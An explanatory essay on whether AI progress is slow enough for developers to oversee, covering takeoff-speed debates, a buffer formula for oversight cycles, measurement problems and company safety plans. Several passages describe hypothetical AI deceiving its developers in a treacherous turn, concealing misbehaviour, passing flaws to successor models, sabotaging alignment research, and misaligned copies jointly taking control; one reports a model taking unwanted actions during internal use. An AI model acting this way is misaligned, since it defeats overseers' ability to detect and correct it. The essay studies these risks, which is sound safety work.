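# Smooth AI progress and progress slow enough to oversee

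## Continuous progress, fast progress and learning by iteration

Progress in artificial intelligence is continuous when each new system is only somewhat more capable than the ones before it. It is slow enough to oversee when people have time to test each system, understand the results and fix any problems before a much stronger one arrives. Progress can be continuous and still be too fast for anyone to keep up. Writers on AI safety have often called both properties "slow". This confusion matters because many plans for making AI safe depend on learning from each system in turn.

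Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case of this kind. They suppose that AI systems do all the research into improving AI software, and they track the quality of that software, which is roughly how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of computer chips. On their central estimates, the quality first doubles in four and a half months. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. After about seventeen months, the software is improving more than ten times as fast as it was at the start, and what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. The curve never jumps, and even during the ninth doubling the software improves by only about 5% a day.

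This is a generous illustration, because Chan and colleagues leave limits on computation and data out of the calculation. Their estimates are also uncertain enough that the process could fade instead of speeding up.

### Curves, inputs and takeoff

A line like the one in this example is a capability curve, which shows a measure of what AI systems can do, often plotted against time. It can also be plotted against the inputs to AI research, meaning the computation, data and research effort that go into building the systems. The two plots can look very different. If a developer suddenly put ten times as much computation into a model, its capability might jump when plotted against time but stay exactly on trend when plotted against computation.

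The pace of such a curve is usually stated as its doubling time, the time the measured quantity takes to double. One widely used quantity is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to Chan and colleagues, horizons on METR's measure at first doubled roughly every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Both curves are smooth, but in a year a one-hour horizon grows to a little over three hours at the older rate and to sixteen hours at the newer one.

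Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Research effort is one of the inputs to AI progress, so automation creates a feedback loop in which better systems do more research, and that research yields better systems. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme version, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion." CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that many later descriptions also focus on dramatic scenarios in which AI development rapidly becomes fully automated. AI research is already partly automated. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

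Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Authors define its start and end differently, and some measure it by what AI systems can do, others by the systems' effect on the world. Several of the disagreements below depend on that choice.

### Why continuity matters for safety

Training might give an AI system a goal its developers did not intend. The system might perform well in every test, because the developers would modify it if it behaved badly, and pursue its own goal only once nobody could stop it. Safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. In 2019, Matthew Barnett described two ways to guard against it. Developers can try to ensure that no system ever deceives them, or they can deal with deceptive systems as they appear, by noticing during use that a system is pursuing an unintended goal, shutting it down and changing how they train the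 next one.

Which of these is sensible depends on how smooth progress is. If one system might be far more capable than all earlier ones, its developers must succeed on their only attempt. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, any earlier AI that people use to monitor it will be nearly as capable. Barnett thought a failure in that case would probably resemble a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's.

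A system too weak to succeed has no reason to try, so a long run of well-behaved models may show only that none of them could yet have succeeded. Barnett answered that a system able to hide its intentions indefinitely has in effect already succeeded, and that before any such system exists, a weaker one will try and fail, giving developers a fault to study. This is plausible but far from certain, and it doesn't address how developers would fix the fault. Developers who catch a deceptive system may not know what caused the deception, and they could patch symptoms until the tests pass without removing the cause.

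Even when faults appear early, people have to run the tests, interpret the results, change the training or the safeguards, and check that the change worked. An oversight cycle is the time from starting to test a model to having a checked fix in place for what the tests found. Continuous progress gives people a weaker system to learn from, but it doesn't guarantee them the months they need to complete a cycle.

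The size of the jump in capability between releases matters as well as the overall rate of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that AI-driven research could enlarge these jumps and so remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. If a developer on the schedule from Chan and colleagues released a model every four months, software quality would rise less than twofold between releases at the start, but more than sixteenfold in the last four months of the seventeen-month schedule. Progress would be smooth throughout, but users and outside testers with access only to the released models would see something very like a leap.

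### How "slow" and "continuous" came apart

Early terms for takeoff speed referred to clock time. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By those definitions, the seventeen months in the example above would count as moderate.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a new definition of "slow takeoff" in a 2018 essay. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and, similarly, over eight years before the first two-year doubling). This definition requires a period of very fast growth before an even faster one, but sets no lower limit on how soon that growth begins. Even a slow takeoff would be fast in the everyday sense. A four-year doubling needs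 growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year, the starting rate in Christiano's example, output takes about 23 years to double.

Christiano expected this because, he argued, people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. His view implies that AI would transform the world earlier than the rival view does, because weaker systems would already be doing a great deal. One heading in the essay reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's probability for a fast takeoff as about one in three.

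Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to the essay passage by passage in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought it disingenuous to advertise slow takeoff as the view on which AI matters sooner, since people who hold it usually expect the largest effects later than he did. His deeper objection was that smooth technological progress need not have smooth consequences. He gave the example of the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which was certainly preceded by a pile that fell just short, but only by about an hour. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, added rather little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. He argued that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways", even if one can always find, with enough hindsight, some quantity that changed gradually.

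One of Yudkowsky's examples was deception, which bears directly on learning by iteration. An AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing from its operators will come before one that can conceal all of it. Yudkowsky expected the first AI to do nothing suspicious, because it would risk being caught, and the second to act. A small increase in capability would then produce a very large change in behaviour.

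He also pointed out that humans have had a far greater effect on the world than chimpanzees, although their brains are similar. Christiano's essay had anticipated this argument. It replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will optimise AI for it, so AI's usefulness should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky found this reply too weak to support a forecast, but he presented his own examples only as possibilities that nobody had ruled out. They do show that gradual improvement in the machinery doesn't guarantee gradual change in its effects, but not that abrupt change is likely.

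*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* identifies a separate problem with using world output as the measure. AI may improve gradually for years while it is too small a part of the economy to change the total much. If an AI sector makes up 1% of output and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still, total output goes from 100 to 109 after one year, 199 after two and 1,099 after three. The AI sector's growth rate never changes, yet total output doubles within one year without first doubling over a four-year period, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition.

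Barnett had wanted to stop describing takeoff in terms of speed altogether. In the same 2019 piece, he defined a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress, and no single project gets far ahead of all the others. He wrote that continuous does not necessarily mean slow. His example was the generation of faces by generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In 2014 the technique produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 its faces were close to photographs. Each project in between added small improvements and more computation to the one before, and these improvements came quickly, without any huge leap.

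Barnett thought that clock time mattered less than whether one project would get far ahead of the others. That view is reasonable for the question he had in mind, which was who might gain overwhelming power and how suddenly. It fits less well with dealing with faults as they come up, a strategy he also defended, because whether anyone finishes a repair depends on how many months pass between one system and the next.

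In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI takeoff would take. In his model, capability rises continuously with "effective compute", or computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites his median estimate as three years. Even with continuous progress, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would take less than one year and about a 60% chance that it would take less than five.

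Davidson's reasoning depends only on how much more effective compute the stronger AI requires and how fast effective compute is growing by then. His best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, but he thought it could be far smaller. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs roughly ten times the training computation. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year and thought hundredfold growth was possible. Without any jump in progress, a tenfold gap would close in about seventeen months at the lower rate and six months at the higher, while a gap of 10,000 would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher.

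Davidson warned that his probabilities were not robust, and they depend heavily on how much computation human-level AI will need. They also cover only the progress up to human-level AI. His best guess was that going from there to AI that greatly surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks would take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. He has since co-written work on the subject with Chan.

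In his review of Davidson's report, the blogger Scott Alexander admitted that he had called this kind of scenario a "slow" takeoff, and corrected himself with a comparison. The face of Mount Everest is continuous, in that the ground a millimetre away from any point is at nearly the same height, but skiing down it is dangerous because it is steep and turning takes time.

Several people have tried to replace the term "slow takeoff". One proposal was to call takeoff gradual or sudden, and to keep "short" and "long" for the time until powerful AI arrives. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, preferred "smooth" and "sharp", and made the case again in 2024 in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. In a smooth takeoff, weaker AI systems are already speeding up the development of stronger ones, so he weakly expected it to take less calendar time than a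 sharp one. He argued that policymakers who heard "slow" would assume the opposite. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats slow and continuous as separate properties, and notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow" but probably means both.

Whether progress is smooth or steep depends on the scale used to measure it. Google DeepMind's plan assumes that there will be no large jumps in capability relative to the inputs to research, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. For overseers, the relevant measure is how much capability changes during one oversight cycle. Progress without jumps can still be too fast for them to oversee. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even smooth development can place demands on evaluation and intervention that existing safeguards and timely responses cannot meet.

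## When a smooth curve is slow enough to correct

Suppose a developer starts testing a new model in January and has a verified fix in place by July. Whether July is soon enough depends on how capable the developer's models are by then and how capable a model the January safeguards can contain. Knowing that capabilities rose smoothly between the two dates isn't enough to determine either.

### Three horizontal axes for one curve

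Developers can plot capability against inputs, calendar time or completed oversight cycles. Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity is about inputs, and some famous jumps look smaller when plotted against them. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that small teams with modest hardware had produced that trend. Forecasters should have expected some extra improvement once a large company put new effort, data and computation into the problem. One forecaster who extended the trend in 2011 expected superhuman play within four years and was off by only a year.

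But inputs can grow very quickly. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, write that a company whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. If those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. A 100,000-fold increase is about seventeen doublings of research effort, and capability could rise steadily with each doubling yet look almost vertical on a graph plotted by year.

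Hiring staff, running trials and passing laws all take calendar time. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of surprise, but even an accurate forecast is of little use to people who don't have time to act on it.

The third axis counts completed oversight cycles. Each mark is the moment a checked fix goes into place, and the height gained between two marks is how far capability rose while people worked on the next fix. If oversight speeds up exactly as fast as research does, a curve that steepens against the calendar stays straight on this axis. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly suggests that a jump in calendar time would look closer to the trend when plotted against the cognitive labour spent on analysing and preparing for it, much of which AI would supply. But labour isn't quite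 the same as completed cycles, because extra analysts can't finish a cycle early if one of its steps involves waiting.

### The condition

A curve is slow enough to correct if the capability gained during one oversight cycle never exceeds the safety buffer. The safety buffer is the additional capability that developers have shown their existing safeguards can handle.

For steady exponential growth, this gives a simple formula. If capability doubles every D months, then over a cycle of T months it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D). If the safeguards cover a b-fold rise, that factor must be no larger than b. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

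T ≤ D × log₂(b)

The logarithm is the number of doublings in the buffer, so it is one for a twofold buffer, two for a fourfold buffer, and three for an eightfold buffer. A cycle can last at most that many doubling times.

The table applies this to the time horizon, using a six-month cycle for illustration. The seven-month and 89-day rows roughly match the older and newer growth rates of METR's measure, and the one-month row is hypothetical.

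| Doubling time | Growth in a six-month cycle | Longest cycle with a twofold buffer | Longest cycle with a fourfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 7 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 89 days | 178 days |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 1 month | 2 months |

A fourfold buffer is ample at the seven-month rate. At the 89-day rate, the developer who started in January runs out of buffer about five days before the fix is ready. At the one-month rate, a developer whose best model had a one-hour horizon in January would have a model with a 64-hour horizon, or about eight working days, by July.

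Each doubling of the buffer gives developers only one more doubling time, so whenever the doubling time halves, they have to square the buffer to keep the same cycle.

They also need a buffer to begin with. If the safeguards can't contain even the current model, b is less than one, its logarithm is negative, and no cycle is short enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. A constant gap may already be unsafe, while a widening one may still be within an adequate margin. The paper also compares the time between important changes to a system with the time people need to respond. If people need longer to respond, that doesn't prove the safeguards have failed, because existing restrictions may cover the changes and developers can postpone deployment.

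The formula assumes that developers check each fix on their newest model. If they check it only on the model they started with, the new safeguards are already one cycle out of date when deployed and must last another cycle, until the next fix arrives. The buffer then has to cover two cycles of growth. With six-month cycles, that is 3.3-fold growth at the seven-month rate and 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

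### Smooth curves that fail and jumps that pass

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, began a 2022 essay on continuity with two drawings of cliffs. One was a step function, which jumps from one value to another, and the other was a very steep but continuous curve that looked the same from a distance. Kulveit thought the difference mattered because even a steep continuous rise passes through intermediate systems, which people can study.

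How long the climb takes also matters for oversight. A reader of the essay suggested looking at Lipschitz continuity, a stricter property that, unlike ordinary continuity, limits how steep a curve can be at any point. The condition above is a limit of this kind. If capability never doubles in less than D months, a cycle that satisfies the formula will always be short enough.

The automated-research schedule from Chan and colleagues is smooth but becomes too fast to correct. Suppose software quality is the capability that matters, a cycle lasts six months and the buffer is fourfold. A cycle that begins on the first day is safe, because quality grows about 2.7-fold before it ends. A cycle that begins after the first doubling, four and a half months in, uses almost the whole buffer, because the next two doublings take just over six months. Every later cycle exceeds the buffer, and in the last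 six months of the seventeen-month schedule, quality rises roughly fiftyfold. A bigger buffer would delay the failure, but no fixed buffer would prevent it if the doublings kept getting shorter at this rate.

A sudden jump can be safer than this. If a new training method makes a developer's next model three times as capable as the last, and the developer then builds nothing stronger for a year, a fourfold buffer covers the jump and there is time for two full cycles before the next one. Actual progress always comes in steps. Another reader of Kulveit's essay noted that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was plainly discrete, so the question is how big the steps are.

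Google DeepMind's plan also accepts sudden improvements, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model shouldn't go from being incapable of a task to doing it reliably in a single jump. Surprises should be rare enough for the company to handle, since emergency efforts take a lot of resources. And a jump should affect only a narrow capability, because the model's other weaknesses would then limit what it could do with its new skill. This last condition protects less against misuse, because a person may be able to supply the skills the model lacks.

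Smoothness makes capability easier to forecast, and developers can use the forecast to decide how large a buffer they need. According to the plan, less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, and with no predictability at all, adequate protection would be too burdensome. Kulveit saw a second advantage in that overseers can notice a curve getting steeper and then slow down or pause. This works only if they are willing to stop and can do so before the buffer runs out.

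### What looks smooth depends on the measure

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. On an ordinary scale, it curves upwards ever more steeply.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates this with two models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is about 1.3 doublings. On a linear scale, it is 426 minutes, which is more than the entire gain from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

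The essay calls the second reading implausible. It suggests that the exponential growth may come from how people work, since the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A modest gain in ability would then multiply the length of the tasks an AI could complete. For example, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than outside engineers at tasks from maintaining METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable.

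The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark scores, follows a much straighter line than the time horizon. According to the essay, the two graphs are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched differently. The index's zero and units are conventions. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, so it would be meaningless to say that safeguards cover a model with twice today's score. The formula's b needs a quantity with a true zero, such as time.

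Scoring rules can also make gradual progress look like a leap. Suppose a model must get all twenty steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Google DeepMind's plan cites research that found that most apparent leaps on one large collection of tests involved similarly strict scoring rules, and that the curves became smoother with other measures. Yet the plan also notes that the strict measure is often the one people care about. For example, a hacker who completes only nineteen of the twenty steps of a break-in may get nothing.

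The choice of test questions has a similar effect. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a model's score rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. The score alone doesn't show whether the model has become much better at mathematics or has learned one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need.

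That essay accepts time horizons more readily, because they estimate something real. *General capability* questions even these, partly because METR's test suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from one set to the other. METR's curve does bend upwards at about that point. *General capability* suggests this as a possible explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024, and notes that the Epoch index may have a similar flaw, in which case the two measures wouldn't be independent evidence.

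Progress on a single task can look different from average progress. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) reads METR's work as evidence of surges, in which models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that an MIT team led by Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson studied thousands of real tasks across the US economy and found a smooth, predictable rise instead.

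Averaging may account for some of this difference. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task goes from 20% to 80% while the time horizon grows sixteenfold. That takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and just under a year if it doubles every 89 days. If thousands of tasks make this transition at different times, their average will rise gently. But if one of those tasks is dangerous, the people guarding against it have to respond to that task's steeper curve rather than the average.

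These problems affect the formula more than the condition behind it. Stretching the vertical axis changes the doubling time and the apparent size of the buffer, but it doesn't change which of two models scores higher. Developers can therefore state the buffer as the highest capability level at which their safeguards can still contain a model, and ask whether any model will pass that level before the next fix is ready. They need growth rates only to forecast when a model will pass it.

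Even ranking models is difficult if "capability" means everything at once. *AI benchmarking* points out that some models solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than their rivals but more of the harder ones. The buffer should therefore refer to specific capabilities that could cause harm. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* recommends being similarly specific in public debate about AI, for example by using incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software vulnerabilities and the results of hacking tests to judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk. A useful buffer for hacking would specify the attacks that a company's monitoring and restrictions have stopped in tests, and leave room for harder attacks than its current models can carry out.

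Developers would need a separate buffer for each kind of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an aggregate score can hide a serious weakness in one area behind improvements elsewhere. It also stresses that the same model may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another because its tools and permissions differ. A company that connects an existing model to more powerful tools could therefore use up some of its buffer without any new training.

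Users can do the same without the company's involvement. Google DeepMind's plan notes that improvements made after a model's main training can add capability with little compute. If someone outside the company finds a technique that works through ordinary access to a deployed model, many users could quickly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. Developers who measure the buffer only against the model they originally tested would miss these gains.

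### Whether the lessons carry over

Developers can't test safeguards on a model that doesn't exist yet. Any claim that their safeguards cover a fourfold rise is an extrapolation from weaker models, and it holds only if stronger models fail in similar ways.

Kulveit thought that many disagreements about AI safety came down to whether people expect sharp boundaries between AI systems or continuity. People who expect sharp boundaries divide systems into weak ones, which can't kill everyone but can't help much with alignment either, and strong ones, which could do both. They expect methods that work on one kind to fail on the other. People who expect continuity think there will be systems in between, such as ones that try to deceive their operators but do it badly. Kulveit doubted that evidence would get the two groups to agree, because good researchers can usually fit new observations to the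 view they already hold.

He gave a simple example of how the systems in between might help. Developers train a large model and continually check it against tasks designed to reveal deception. If progress is continuous, the model won't go from being very bad at deception to being unstoppable in one training step. At some point it will show deceptive tendencies while still being clumsy about them, and researchers can then test possible fixes on a real case.

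This depends on the model revealing its misalignment, and a system too weak to win has no reason to do that. A commenter on Barnett's 2019 post suggested that such a system could instead behave well, become trusted, and subtly influence the design of later systems so that they shared its flaw. If the usual way of building AI kept producing such systems, most AIs in use would eventually be misaligned, and people could no longer rely on them to stop one another.

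The commenter agreed that gradual progress would give more warning, because some systems, especially weaker ones, would presumably misbehave too soon. Barnett answered that failed attempts would come first, but added that he was not proposing this as a standard for safety. His answer depends on weaker systems misjudging their chances. If they can tell when they would be caught, there may be few failures to learn from. Neither he nor the commenter offered evidence on how well such systems would judge this.

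A second commenter thought that detecting misalignment might not be enough. Developers might learn to build misaligned superhuman systems, each too weak to take over alone, before they learned to build aligned ones. These systems would still mostly follow instructions, so companies would make money by deploying more of them. Each deployment would add only a little risk, but at some unpredictable point the misaligned systems might together become powerful enough to take control. A buffer that covers one copy of a model wouldn't rule this out, so developers would also have to consider how many copies are in use and what they could do together. Kulveit raised a related concern that people could end up powerless and confused about what was happening even if developers had aligned each system almost perfectly.

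The commenters also disagreed about whether developers could fix the faults they found. One expected that people who could build such systems could probably also build an aligned one if they had a reliable test for misalignment that was easy to run. Another expected even a careful project with a lead of several years to lose that lead, ignore some of its tests, or patch symptoms until a system found a loophole.

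This commenter quoted a comparison with the programming language C to explain how a fault could be so hard to remove. In the early 1970s, C's designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length. The decision seemed small, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later.

The more optimistic commenter partly accepted this. Even a perfect test, applied to a finished system, might reveal only that the training process produces misaligned systems, not how to design a better process. The test would be much more useful during training, because developers could go back to the point where the system became misaligned and work out what they had done wrong. They would also find some faults before the model was complete, which would shorten the oversight cycle. But the sceptic doubted that any test could be reliable enough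 against a superintelligent system trying to beat it.

Lessons carry over more easily between systems of similar design. CeSIA notes that if most advanced AIs are variations on the same basic model, a solution to alignment for one might work for the others, although a basic flaw could also affect them all at once. A new training method could keep lessons from carrying over even if capability stayed exactly on trend. Developers would then have to find out which old results still applied, and their safeguards might cover much less than they had thought.

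## What developers' safety plans assume

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to use what they learn from each AI system to make the next one safe. All three also expect capabilities to rise without a sudden leap, but they measure the rise in different ways. OpenAI first hoped for gradual progress over calendar time, and later for a series of closely spaced systems. Anthropic tracks capabilities over calendar time and treats the smooth trend mainly as a warning. Google DeepMind assumes only that progress is smooth relative to research inputs.

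### OpenAI

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, by deploying a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each. The aim was to face as few "one shot to get it right" situations as possible. He thought planning was very hard without such experience, because most expert predictions had been wrong so far. A gradual transition would also give the public and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were still fairly low.

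*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the essay on the Alignment Forum, shows that this argument depends on calendar time. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination would be an early arrival of AGI followed by a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would give them more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe. An early arrival would make coordination easier, and it would make a slow takeoff more likely because less spare computing hardware would have built up by then. A developer with a large stock of unused chips could increase its inputs very suddenly.

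One commenter on the forum suspected this argument was a justification for what Altman wanted to do anyway. Early arrival helps coordination only if developers are trying to coordinate, and the commenter thought the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race between them. But the commenter had some sympathy for learning by iteration, since working everything out from first principles might be no easier.

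Altman thought that AI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even if the transition to AGI started slowly, its final stages would probably be fast. If so, OpenAI would have the least time to learn when its systems were most powerful. He proposed that AGI developers coordinate to slow down at critical points, and suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increased the computation used for new models. He also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. Extra time alone wouldn't meet that standard, because capabilities could still advance further than safety during it.

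OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) relies on a different kind of continuity. It treats the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argued that deployment therefore helps safety, because developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. The company had previously imagined AGI as a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world, which developers could practise for only by treating weak systems with outsized caution.

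Each step in this series is a new system, however much time or computation separates it from the last. OpenAI needs neighbouring systems to be similar enough for lessons from one to apply to the next, but a series doesn't guarantee that. The company cautioned that findings from earlier models or different training methods are useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

Expecting continuous progress also doesn't settle how cautiously to release a model. OpenAI's example of discontinuous thinking was its handling of GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld in 2019 over concerns about malicious use. In an earlier wording of its statement, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, OpenAI called that level of caution "disproportionate". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*,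 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment. His objection seems right. A company can expect smooth progress and still release each model in small stages, which gives it more chances to notice a fault.

OpenAI also expected that some future models might be too risky to deploy widely. It might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the models had developed instead of the models themselves. These measures reduce the danger, but they also mean fewer people can discover what a model can do, so learning from deployment could become slower as models become riskier.

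OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a real example of the method. During limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, the company saw it take unwanted actions that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that close observation can reveal faults that testing misses. But OpenAI repaired one model while hardly anyone could use it, so the example gives little evidence about whether the repair would have been quick enough if the company had kept the model in use or moved straight on to a stronger one.

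By June 2026, OpenAI expected AI systems to set the pace of AI research within a few years. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this prediction in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They described alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, as a hard research problem in itself, and thought that human researchers would need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on it. They also wanted an international organisation that could make it possible to slow down AI development when safety and alignment needed to catch up. They were comparing the speed of safety research with the speed of capability research, as well as asking for more time.

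Three months later, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gave a bleaker assessment. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026), he worried that nobody was prepared for what would happen if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly. He thought developers might have to slow down when they could no longer show with confidence that their systems were safe, and said that OpenAI was prepared to hold off on further scaling when necessary. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems (Fortune, 2026). But they also need to know when to stop, and TechRepublic reports that Pachocki is concerned that monitoring is becoming less reliable.

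### Anthropic

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe most AI progress as incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Favaro and Clark use this description to explain why AI could automate so much of the work, and do not claim that the process makes AI safe.

The process works well for faults that get in the way of research. If a training run crashes, developers have to fix the problem before they can continue. But a model with a slightly wrong goal may not disrupt research, so developers wouldn't have to fix its alignment before building the next model.

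Favaro and Clark report that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and that they have not yet seen the trend level off. They expect that in 2027 AI could take on tasks that take a skilled person weeks. They say the futures they consider most likely leave far less room to prepare than a stall would.

In one of these futures, AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. The slowest part of the process then limits its overall speed, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a software change takes nine days to write and one day to review, an AI that wrote it instantly would make the whole process only ten times faster. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck in its work.

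A bottleneck like this can help safety, because development can't outrun review if a person must review every change before it is added. But a company in a race has a strong reason to remove the delay, either by handing the review to AI or by reviewing less. Reviewing code also doesn't reveal what goals a model trained with that code has learned.

In the most extreme future, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends largely on how much computing power is available. People spend most of their effort checking the work. Favaro and Clark write that the outcome for alignment in this case is among the things they are "least certain about". The models might be aligned and skilled enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Or the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models might become more common and harder to understand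 as each model built the next, until people lost control.

This second possibility involves no jump. Suppose that one in a million of a model's actions is misaligned and that the rate doubles with each generation. After ten generations, the rate is about one in a thousand. People have more than three years to notice and reverse the trend if each generation takes four months, but less than five months if each takes two weeks.

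Favaro and Clark warn that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which path AI progress is taking. More time would help only if people could use it to build such tools. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing AI development so that alignment research can keep up, and expects it would slow its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

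### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is the most explicit of the plans about what it measures progress against. It assumes that capability grows roughly continuously relative to computation, data and research effort, not calendar time. Even a sudden acceleration therefore counts as a jump only if capability speeds up relative to those inputs.

The researchers conclude from this assumption that they can test their methods step by step and discover mistakes that appear only as capabilities improve. They also conclude that they can concentrate on what might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, rather than prepare for arbitrarily powerful AI. They therefore leave some dangers for later, including those specific to superintelligence and the possibility that a model's goals change as it learns during use. They expect to see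 these risks coming in time to deal with them, as long as safety research accelerates along with capabilities.

The researchers' case for continuous progress is fairly strong. When thousands of people work on different parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves overall progress limited by the others. The researchers also searched published work for sudden gains and found only a few tasks on which models had jumped from chance to over 90% accuracy. They describe two, a set of arithmetic word problems and a test of reasoning about past bets, and both jumps came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation. This supports the view that progress is smooth relative to inputs, but a developer who increases inputs tenfold in one step may still be surprised. The plan can still work if jumps are not too large, too frequent or too general.

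The researchers acknowledge that if AI improves itself, new capabilities could appear before anyone has developed protections against them. They propose using AI for safety research too. Safety and capability researchers both run experiments, build datasets and design training signals, so AI that speeds up these tasks should help both groups at roughly similar rates in the near future. The researchers can't predict which group will benefit more in the longer term. They say developers may have to invest more in applying AI to safety if capability research gains much more, but leave the details to future work.

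This remedy also depends on having an AI that people can trust. The plan includes measures such as monitoring and restricted access to stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm. Even if these measures work, they may not make the model try its best to align its successor, and it could sabotage the research in ways that are hard to detect.

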